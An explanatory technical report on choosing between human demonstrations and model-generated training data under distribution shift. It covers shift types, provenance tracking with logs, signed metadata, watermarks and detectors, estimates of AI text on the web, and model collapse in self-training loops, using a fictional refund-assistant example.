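# When AI systems should prefer human demonstrations to their own generated data under distribution shift

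## What the choice is and what changes when the data shift

A machine-learning system learns a task from examples, which can come from people or from the system itself. A record of support staff settling a complaint, or of a driver steering round a bend, can serve as a *demonstration*, which is an example of a person or another named expert doing the task, for the system to imitate. The system can also answer questions and then train on its own answers, at little cost and in almost any quantity. Either kind of data can stop matching the situations in which the system is used, a mismatch that researchers call *distribution shift*. When this happens, the developer has to choose between paying people for demonstrations and continuing to use the model's own output, and the better choice depends on what has shifted.

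Suppose a food-delivery company trains a language model to settle refund claims, using ten thousand claims that support staff settled last year. Most were about missing items and late meals. The staff gave a refund if the customer complained within 48 hours of delivery and the order record supported the complaint. In spring the company starts delivering groceries and gets claims about bruised fruit and substituted brands, but the 48-hour rule still holds. In autumn the company cuts the window to 24 hours, so a customer who reports a missing item after 30 hours should no longer get a refund.

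The example is fictional, but companies do run such assistants. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the food-delivery platform Keeta, where a language model handles refunds, cancellations and missing items in seven regions while managers revise the procedures on their own schedule.

### Three kinds of shift

The *target distribution* is the set of situations the system will face, each with its frequency and its right answer. If $x$ is a situation (here the customer's message and the order record) and $y$ is an answer, then $p(x)$ is how often the situation comes up and $p(y|x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer to it. Their product is the joint distribution, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) uses this factorisation to sort shifts by which factor has changed.

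In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y|x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The groceries are another example. Last year's settled claims are still correct, but hardly any are relevant to bruised fruit. New human decisions on grocery claims fill this gap, and the company needs them only for the new kinds of claim. The model can extrapolate to these claims, and its answers may well be right because the rule hasn't changed, but training on them unchecked only reinforces its initial guesses.

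*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y|x)$, meaning that the same situation now has a different right answer. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example similar to the refund rule, in which the same borrower may carry a different risk after a change in loan policy or interest rate. When the refund window shrinks, every old decision to pay a claim filed between 24 and 48 hours becomes an example of a mistake, while decisions outside that band are as good as before. The model's own answers are no better inside the band, because the model learned the old rule and will keep reproducing it. New human decisions reflect the new rule, provided the staff have learned it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort, so a learner needs a later phase of learning that informs it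 of the change, possibly through new labelled examples.

The learner can also cause the shift. A *policy* is a system's way of choosing actions, and in *policy-induced shift* those actions bring the learner into situations that its training data did not contain. Suppose the assistant promises that a courier will ring back, something no member of staff ever promised. The customer's next message is about the missing call, and nothing in the records shows how to answer it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robotics example in which a slightly misaligned grasp leads to views no demonstrator ever saw. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi$ for the situations that a policy $\pi$ meets and $d_{\pi^*}$ for those the expert meets. Ordinary imitation minimises error over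 $d_{\pi^*}$, but the system has to perform over $d_\pi$.

Fresh human data do not necessarily help with this. If the company records its staff at work for another month, it gets more samples from $d_{\pi^*}$, which still don't include the broken promise. The model's own conversations do include it, but the answers in them are the model's.

For the Keeta assistant, Jiang and colleagues first trained an open model of 31 billion parameters to imitate logged conversations, which raised its success rate on simulated cases from 79.0% to 93.0%. Yet an automated inspection confirmed failures in 6.42% of its conversations, up from 5.59% before the training. They attribute the increase to errors that appear only once the model acts on its own. On a test of 559 cases, however, the two rates amount to roughly 36 failures and 31, which is too small a difference to rely on. After five rounds of training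 on failures from the assistant's own conversations, the rate fell to 1.97%, or 11 cases. This drop is more persuasive, although engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions.

A learner's errors and changes in its environment can shift the data at the same time. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) separate the shift caused by a drone's policy from the shift caused by an uncertain environment, and address each with a different method.

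Some of these terms have other meanings in the literature. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use "covariate shift" to mean that a learner ends up in situations that differ from the expert's. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) lists a further type, *prior probability shift*, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. For example, a larger share of insurance claims might be fraudulent, while fraudulent claims still read the same. An ambiguous claim is then more likely to be fraudulent than it was, so old human judgements about such claims also become outdated.

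### Who chose the situations, and who supplied the answers

Whether training data is "human or self-generated" depends on two separate questions: who or what chose the situations, and who or what supplied the answers to them. The table shows the combinations, using a classification made for this report rather than an established taxonomy.

| | A person or other expert supplies the answers | The model supplies the answers |
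|---|---|---|
| **People choose the situations** | Behaviour cloning; for text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Self-training on human-written prompts |
| **The learner produces the situations** | DAgger | Fully self-generated loop |

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a model to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. *Supervised fine-tuning* does the same for a language model, which learns to reproduce given answers. In *DAgger*, introduced by Ross and colleagues, the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. In self-training on human-written prompts, the model tries to solve the problems posed and keeps the solutions that agree with a reference answer or with its own majority vote. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) observe in *On-Policy Self-Training* that such methods "remove answers but not problems".

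Their own method uses no human-written questions or answers. The model receives only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra" and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It keeps the question if it reaches the same answer in a fresh context and again after a paraphrase, unless it already gets that answer on every attempt. On a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by 10.2 points. But the right answers to an algebra exam do not change from one month to the next. An assistant that had learned the 48-hour rule would also approve the 30-hour claim in a fresh context and after a paraphrase, so the outdated answer would pass both checks. Repeated training on model output also risks *model collapse*, a loss of accuracy or variety over the rounds.

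The table separates covariate and policy-induced shift, which are problems with the situations in the data, from concept shift, which is a problem with the answers. This distinction is useful because a developer can often fix one without paying for the other. For example, customers submit the grocery claims for free, so the company has to pay only for the decisions.

Real systems can combine features of several cells. In Keeta's later rounds, the situations come from the assistant's own conversations, and the teacher is the same model with a diagnosis and a corrected answer in its prompt, which is called *self-distillation*. An outside frontier model drives the work of producing the correction. The original demonstrations came from GPT-5.4, which had been running the service, and chats with human support staff served only as examples of wording. These demonstrations were therefore not human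 data in the strict sense of text, labels or actions that people produced without a model writing them. Ross and colleagues likewise used a human player as the teacher for a racing game and a planning program as the teacher for Super Mario Bros. A record is called a demonstration because of how it is used in training, and its author may be a machine.

### On-policy and off-policy training

The distinction between *on-policy* and *off-policy* training does not match the table's categories. On-policy training uses sequences that the current model produced, while off-policy training uses sequences from any other source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around this distinction and count replayed output from earlier versions of a model as off-policy. So human demonstrations are off-policy data, but so are another model's answers and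 the refund decisions that the assistant itself wrote before its last update. The terms "online" and "offline" instead describe whether training continues to interact with the world or works from a fixed dataset.

The difference matters for text because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. SFT trains the assistant to continue replies that a support agent began, but in use the assistant continues its own, so policy-induced shift can begin partway through a single reply. However, Zhao and colleagues note that off-policy data can show a model behaviour that it would not reliably produce by itself. For example, a model that never asks for the order number will not learn to ask by training on its own conversations.

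Results so far tend to favour on-policy data, with exceptions. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. When the answers came from a different model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often stayed level or got slightly worse. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality, though changing the generator can change both. At Keeta, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of learning from a few hundred corrected decisions. SFT on the corrected text made the model emit tool calls without stopping, while self-distillation on the model's own samples kept simulated accuracy at 94.1%. They do not attribute the failure to SFT itself, since the same training loss had worked well on a corpus about fifty times larger. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy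 RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm, on competition mathematics and coding.

### Measuring the distance

Talk of data "matching" a target calls for a measure. The usual one is *KL divergence*, which gives in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) how far one probability distribution lies from another:

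$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose that, under the new 24-hour rule, the right course for claims filed the day after delivery is to approve 10% and decline 90%. Last year's staff approved 90% of such claims. The assistant, with the new rule in its prompt, approves 30%. (All these figures are invented.) With the target as $P$, the distance to the old human decisions is

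0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = −0.220 + 1.978 = 1.758 nats,

and the distance to the assistant's decisions is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) = −0.110 + 0.226 = 0.116 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters, and with the assistant as $P$ and the target as $Q$, the second figure becomes 0.154. An assistant that declines every claim scores 0.105 in this reversed order, so it looks better than the one that approves 30%. In the original order its distance is infinite, because it gives probability zero to an answer that is right a tenth of the time. Minimising the divergence in the original order, called the *forward* divergence, pushes a model to cover every answer the target contains, while minimising the *reverse* divergence lets it drop the rarer ones. Sick and colleagues train on a blend of the two that cannot exceed a fixed bound, so that one bad token in a self-written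 hint does not dominate an update.

A small divergence between overall shares is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an assistant could approve exactly 10% of next-day claims and still approve the wrong ones.

### Human data can be off target

In the worked example, the human decisions are about fifteen times as far from the target as the model's own. The label "human" identifies who produced an answer, but not when or under which rule. Demonstrations made before a concept shift are out of date, and adding more of them makes the problem worse.

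Developers also can't always tell from the records which rule is in force. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent from conflicting handbooks, support transcripts and emails. In some tasks, the coding agent can discover certain requirements only by questioning a simulated client. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the evaluation conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. Models generated the benchmark's documents, and the low score has several causes, including shallow searching and too little experimentation. But the coding agents asked the client almost nothing, so they had little chance of learning the requirements that were missing from the documents.

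Attaching the rule to each case partly remedies staleness. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that hidden variables can lie behind a drift, and in the refund case the hidden variable is the rule. Jiang and colleagues include the current procedure in the assistant's input and train on each past failure together with the procedure in force when it occurred. The right answer for a given claim and rule then stays the same, and a new rule changes only the input. An old approval at 30 hours is wrong without the rule attached, but with the 48-hour rule it is still a correct example of following instructions. A revision can also reach the assistant without retraining, if the assistant follows the text it receives.

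Much of the decision thus depends on facts about the data that a developer has to establish before training anything. It is best to start by finding out which data came from people, and when. The next step is to judge whether repeatedly training the model on its own output will degrade it, and to test whether that output has already drifted from the target. The developer can then decide how much human data to use, and whether a *verifier* (a test, program, reward model or person that accepts or rejects generated answers) can replace some of it. The last step is to collect the demonstrations that are still necessary, in situations that the model's own behavior leads to, and to train on them in a way that preserves its other abilities.

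## Establishing which data came from people

Before retraining, the developer has to sort the answers in the refund company's files into four groups: human, model-made, mixed (a person and a model both shaped the answer) and unknown. Staff wrote most of last year's decisions themselves, though some may have pasted a complaint into a chatbot and sent its reply. This year's logs contain claims that the assistant settled alone and claims where a human agent corrected its draft. The files may also include transcripts from a contractor who never explained how they were produced.

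The situation and the answer need separate source labels, since one can come from a person and the other from a model. Data without a label belongs in an unknown group and shouldn't be counted as human, because it may include model text, and unlabelled model text makes it impossible to control how much a model retrains on its own output.

### Records made at creation

The best evidence is a log in which the company's own software records the model's name and version, the prompt, the output and the time whenever a model produces text. The company can match stored conversations against the log to identify almost exactly which text the assistant wrote. The log would also identify demonstrations such as Keeta's, which came from GPT-5.4.

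A log covers only the models whose operator keeps one, so a reply that is missing from the company's log could still have come from a chatbot on an agent's phone. In principle, every provider could store everything its models write and let others search for matches. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, object that this would require scale and coordination, and would mean storing every user's interactions.

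Signed metadata attached to a file can record where the file came from. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The program that creates a file attaches a manifest containing statements about the file's origin and edits, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content). The program then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the holder of that key vouched for those statements and the signed content has not changed since.

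The statements in a manifest can still be false when its signature is valid. For example, an agent could retype a chatbot's answer in a word processor that signs its files. Text copied out of a document also usually loses its manifest, so a missing manifest is hardly evidence of who wrote the text.

### Statistical watermarks

A watermark puts the evidence into the choice of words, so it survives copying. Dathathri and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini chatbot. A language model normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. SynthID-Text replaces that draw with a knockout tournament.

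The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a pseudo-random score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. For a tournament of three rounds, the model then draws eight candidates from its usual probabilities, possibly with repeats, and the software pairs them up. The candidate with the higher score wins each pair, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token. Averaged over seeds, every token keeps its original probability. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and ordinary answers, which was not statistically significant.

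The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes the scores $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ of each token $x_t$ under its seed $r_t$, and averages them over the $T$ tokens of the text and the $m$ rounds:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should score higher. The gap grows with the amount of choice the model had, as a one-round tournament shows. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 with probability 3/4. If they are the same token, that probability stays at 1/2. If two draws differ with probability $d$, the expected score is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}d$.

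When two words are equally likely at every step, $d$ is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. When one word has a probability of 99%, $d$ is about 0.02 and the expected score is 0.505. Over 400 tokens, the average score for unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The first text scores five standard deviations above the unmarked average, so it is easy to recognise. The second scores only 0.2 standard deviations above it and is indistinguishable from human writing. At 100 tokens, the first text is just 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which adds evidence per token, though each further round adds less.

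This is a problem for the refund company, because its replies are short and a well-trained assistant gives either "approved" or "declined" a much higher probability than the other. The documentation for Google's *SynthID* also says that the watermark works less well on factual answers, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The detector can return "uncertain" as well as a yes or no.

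A clear positive from a watermark detector is strong evidence that the text came from a model using that key, although Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to forge the mark. A negative does not rule out models that have no watermark or use another key, including open models whose users have switched the watermark off. The developer also needs access to the detector, which the key's owner may keep private. Xie and Hu mention watermark filtering among the proposed remedies for model collapse in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Filtering seems most practical for a company that watermarks its own assistant's output and wants to recognise that output when it comes back in customers' emails or a contractor's files.

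### Trained detectors and the base rate

When text has no log, signature or watermark, its wording is the only evidence of whether a person wrote it. A detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and model text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained three small detectors on text from 27 language models. The best was 94.8% accurate on the kinds of text it had trained on, but 86.1% accurate on four unfamiliar kinds that included text from GPT-4, a model it had not trained on.

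A new product line or customer group also brings unfamiliar text, so detectors are likely to be least reliable just after a shift. Dathathri and colleagues add that detectors may more often mistake writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, for AI output, and that the differences between human and AI text that detectors rely on may shrink as models improve.

Even a good detector gives very different results depending on how much model text a corpus contains. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. A developer runs it on two corpora of 10,000 documents each and discards every document it flags.

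| | Corpus with 10% model text | Corpus with 60% model text |
|---|---|---|
| Model documents caught | 900 of 1,000 | 5,400 of 6,000 |
| Human documents lost | 180 of 9,000 | 80 of 4,000 |
| Documents kept as human | 8,920 | 4,520 |
| Model documents among those kept | 100 (1.1%) | 600 (13.3%) |

Both corpora lose 2% of their human text. But after cleaning, the second still contains a larger share of model text than the first did before cleaning. Running the same detector again doesn't help, because it will give the remaining documents the same scores.

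The discarded documents also need checking. In the first corpus, people wrote 180 of the 1,080 flagged documents (17%). If the detector's accuracy drops to the 86% that Drayson and colleagues measured on unfamiliar text, with errors equally common in both directions, it flags 860 model documents and 1,260 human ones, so most of the discarded documents are human. If those 1,260 come mainly from non-native speakers, the remaining corpus no longer represents the customers.

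Detectors are better at estimating the share of model text in a corpus than at classifying individual documents, because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. The detector in the table flags 10.8% of the first corpus and 54.8% of the second. A developer who knows its miss and false alarm rates can calculate the true shares from these figures.

### How much of the web is model text

Several groups have used detectors to estimate how much of the public web is written with AI. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in the Common Crawl web archive. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share was 35%.

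Pew Research Center counted any page that scored 0.2 or above on Open Pangram, a detector that rates pages from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), so the 10% includes pages that people wrote and a model edited. The 35% is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. Pew does cite a study by Dolezal and colleagues that used a different method and also found 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

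The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but both label most pages human, so they would often agree by chance. The reported kappa of 0.61, which corrects for this, implies that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. As the researchers point out, the overall trend is therefore more reliable than the label on any one page.

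Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reports a much higher figure of 74.2%. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages, one per domain, that its crawler first found in April 2025. It classified 2.5% as purely AI, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mix. The 74.2% includes every mixed page, however small the AI part. Law gives no error rate for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to launch as a product.

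These results don't necessarily conflict. Bestvater and colleagues' 10% covers both old and new pages, while Ahrefs looked only at newly found pages and used a looser criterion. The Ahrefs figures suggest that "mixed" may be the largest group among new pages, although I would put little weight on the exact percentage.

The share also varies by source. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples from the first half of 2026, it was 9.4% on .com pages, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. The .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669, too few to tell whether that share has changed since 2021.

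After a shift, a developer usually wants recent pages, which contain the most model text. If 35% of the text came from models before filtering, the detector from the worked example would leave 5.2% model text in the text it keeps as human, nearly five times as much as with a starting share of 10%.

### Archives from before late 2022

One way around the problem is to use text from before chatbots were common. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 shows that a page's text existed in 2021. This is better evidence than the date printed on the page, because the page's owner can change both the date and the text at any time.

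Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in the 2021 and 2022 snapshots. Pew Research Center attributes this largely to false alarms, because the commercial detector flagged far fewer of these early pages. Text from before ChatGPT may still be machine-made, since machine translation, template-written reports and earlier language models such as GPT-2 already existed. But the model-made share is probably small enough that filtering with a detector would do more harm than good. At a true share of 0.5%, the detector from the worked example would discard about four human documents for every model document it caught.

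The drawback of an archive from 2021 is that it contains no complaints about the company's groceries and no decisions under the 24-hour rule. It is useful for keeping a model's general command of language close to how people write, but much less useful for teaching it anything that has changed since.

### Paid annotators who use language models

Paying people for new demonstrations does not guarantee that people wrote them either, because the workers may use a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

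In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues tested countermeasures. About 30% of workers used a model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. Both experiments date from 2023 and involve a task that chatbots do well, so they don't show how common the practice is among today's annotators, let alone among specialists working under contract.

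They do suggest that a rule alone is too weak. A collector can record keystrokes and pasting (with the workers' consent), compare the time spent with the length of the answer, and collect some demonstrations in a supervised session for comparison. None of these measures stops a determined worker from retyping an answer from a second screen. Paying for time rather than per item removes some of the incentive to do so.

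The company's own tools can cause the same problem. If the refund screen shows the assistant's suggestion and an agent accepts it with one click, the decision is effectively the model's, but the log will record it under the agent's name. Such examples belong in the mixed group. To get purely human decisions, the company has to hide the suggestion until the agent has answered.

### Using detector scores as weights

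When a text's origin is uncertain, a developer can use the detector's score to make suspect text rarer in training, without deciding document by document. Drayson and colleagues tested this on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. In each round, the current model continued passages, generating 256 tokens from the first 256 of each. The researchers mixed these continuations with human text and trained the next round's model on the mixture, without labels to distinguish the two.

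The detector gives text $i$ a score $q_i$ between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be model-made. The text's chance of selection is then

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}$$

The exponent $b$ corrects for the detector's tendency to classify text as machine-made. The paper's formula gives a value of about 7.5, so a text with a score of 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.5. The researchers allowed repeats and drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, but they drew no text more than ten times.

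They judged the result by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In one setting, human text made up a third of the pool from the second round on, and GPT-2 sampled each token from its 50 most likely options. Over nine rounds, perplexity rose from 29.2 to 31.3 when the model trained on the whole pool, but only from 29.3 to 29.5 with the weighted draw. Final perplexity was lower with the weighted draw in all twelve combinations of model, sampling method and mixture, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of them and by 25.7% in the other.

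GPT-2's perplexity reached 48.4 when the same procedure used no human text. So most of the protection came from having human text in the pool, and the detector added a smaller improvement.

When half the pool was human text, training on the weighted draw even beat training on the human half alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. I'm less sure, because the weighted draw was also larger, which could account for some of the gain.

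The models are tiny by current standards, with 117 million and 360 million parameters. The experiments cover only fine-tuning on open-ended text and include no distribution shift. All the human text came from the same collection as the test data, so text that looked human also resembled the test data. In the refund case, a detector would give a high weight to outdated human approvals too.

### Marking laws

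Some of this guesswork may become unnecessary as laws require AI providers to mark their output. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, is in force. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reach the market on or after August 2, 2026 must comply from that date, and older ones have until December 2, 2026. As of October 2026, the duty therefore does not yet apply to many models already in use. It also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, so a lot of mixed text will remain unmarked.

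In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives the technical details. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports that the media standards body IPTC interprets the code to mean that providers should use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, while logging is optional. IPTC also notes that signatories agree to preserve existing marks, as far as technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's content.

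California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is narrower and doesn't cover text, so it won't help identify which conversations in a refund corpus came from people. The act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio that includes the system's name and version and the time of creation. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, set the act's start date at August 2, 2026.

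Neither law adds marks to text already on the web. For some years, it will be as hard as it is now to tell whether a person wrote an unmarked text.

### What to record for each example

A company can't recover most of this information later, but it can easily save it at the time. The minimum record is probably the following, shown for one refund decision.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin of the situation | Message from a customer, copied from the app |
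| Author of the answer | Support agent 114; for a model, its name, version and prompt |
| Help from a model | Assistant's draft visible; agent changed the decision |
| Date of the answer | October 3 |
| Rule in force | Refund policy with the 24-hour window |
| Evidence of origin | Company log; otherwise a signature, watermark result, archive snapshot or detector score, with the detector's version |
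| Group | Mixed |

The evidence field lets the developer re-sort the data when a better detector appears, or drop every record whose label is based only on a detector score. It also prevents teams that receive the files later from mistaking a guess for a fact.

The date should be when someone gave the answer, since an export or upload can happen months later. The rule should have its own field because staff may keep applying the old one for a while after a change. If a decision has neither a date nor a rule and the claim falls between 24 and 48 hours, the company should leave the decision out of training until someone has checked it against the current rule.

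## Judging whether a self-training loop will degrade

Once the refund company has sorted its records, it knows how many of this year's decisions the assistant made. The assistant's next version could train on those decisions, and each later version could train on the decisions of the one before it. Each version can pass its errors on to the next, which may lead to model collapse. A model with only two parameters is enough to show how this happens.

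### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose the company uses a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to model how many hours after delivery customers complain. In each round, the current model generates $n$ values and the developer fits the next model to them. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable, gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

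The second formula measures deviations from the sample's own mean, and these are on average a little smaller than deviations from the true mean. Its expected value is therefore $(1-\frac{1}{n})\sigma^2$ rather than $\sigma^2$. Every round applies the same factor again, so after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$ values per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. With $n = 10{,}000$, 99% remains.

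The model's mean also drifts, because each sample mean differs from the current model's mean by a random error with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and nothing in later rounds can correct it. Over $t$ rounds, these errors add up to a variance of $\sigma_0^2\left[1-(1-\frac{1}{n})^t\right]$. After 100 rounds with $n = 100$, this is 63% of the original variance, so the mean is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started. This share and the share of variance the model retains always add up to 100%, because the variance the model loses becomes uncertainty about its mean. Eventually, the model produces a single value determined by chance.

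The 37% is an average over many loops, and a few with unusually high variance pull it up. In the median loop, only about 13% is left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the shrinkage on average, but the loop still degrades. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this unbiased estimator the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average variance stays constant only because a shrinking minority of loops has ever larger variance. With $n = 100$, the median loop retains about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

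### Why rare cases vanish first

Now suppose the model generates whole claims, each of a particular type, and the next model copies each type's share from the sample. A type with share $q$ is missing from a sample of $M$ claims with probability $(1-q)^M$. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can never come back. The table shows the chance that a type has vanished when each round generates 1,000 claims.

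| Original share of the type | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.004% | about 18% |
| 10% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Rare types disappear first because chance affects small counts proportionally more. A type with an expected count of 1 often gets a count of 0, whereas a type with an expected count of 100 rarely drops below 70. Common types last longer, but Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop ends with a single surviving type, and that each type's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. A type that starts at 10% therefore has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing.

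A language model never assigns any text a probability of exactly zero, so a lost case can reappear in principle. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides finite samples: the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit even with unlimited data. These errors can add sequences that no person would write, as well as remove ones that people do write.

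A model's sampling settings can reduce the variety of its data far more than chance does. Developers often lower the *temperature*, which makes probable answers even more probable. For a Gaussian, a temperature of 0.7 multiplies the variance by 0.7 in every round, however many values the model generates, so only 3% is left after ten rounds. Sampling noise alone, with 10,000 values per round, would leave 99.9%. A company that generates plenty of data will lose little variance to chance over a few rounds, but its sampling settings can still remove the rare cases.

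### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, July 2024) tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then had it continue every 64-token block of the training set with 64 tokens of its own. The continuations became the training data for the next generation, and the researchers repeated this for nine generations, with five runs per setting.

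The models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity when none of the original data was kept, but the loss was minor when a random 10% of it was added in every generation. The two settings aren't entirely comparable, because the first used five passes through the data and the second used ten.

Over successive generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but the text also included more sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The output also contained many repeated phrases, a common problem in text generation. To rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse, the researchers reran the experiment with a penalty for repetition, but the models performed worse and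 their perplexity doubled.

These results show that a loop can degrade, but the set-up made failure more likely. The model was tiny, even for its time. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so suppresses rare ones. In the harsher setting, they also discarded all earlier data at every generation. Even so, the models remained far better at the task than the original model without fine-tuning.

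### Replacing the data or keeping them

Each round, a self-training loop can *replace* its earlier data with the new output or *accumulate* data by adding the new output to what it already has. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training small language models from scratch in every round. The starting data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in each round the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories.

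| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

For the small GPT-2, replacing the data each round raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 over ten rounds. Sampling at the low temperature did much more damage, as the Gaussian example would suggest, but accumulating the data prevented the damage in both cases.

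An accumulating model also trains on more text, which could explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers ran replacement with a purely synthetic dataset that grew just as fast. The loss in round 4 was 2.18, lower than with ordinary replacement but still well above the starting point. So the original data contributed something that more model output could not. The slight improvement under accumulation is less informative, because these models also took more training steps.

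GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so humans did not write the "real" data in this experiment. Keeping a fixed source that matched the test data protected the model, regardless of who wrote it.

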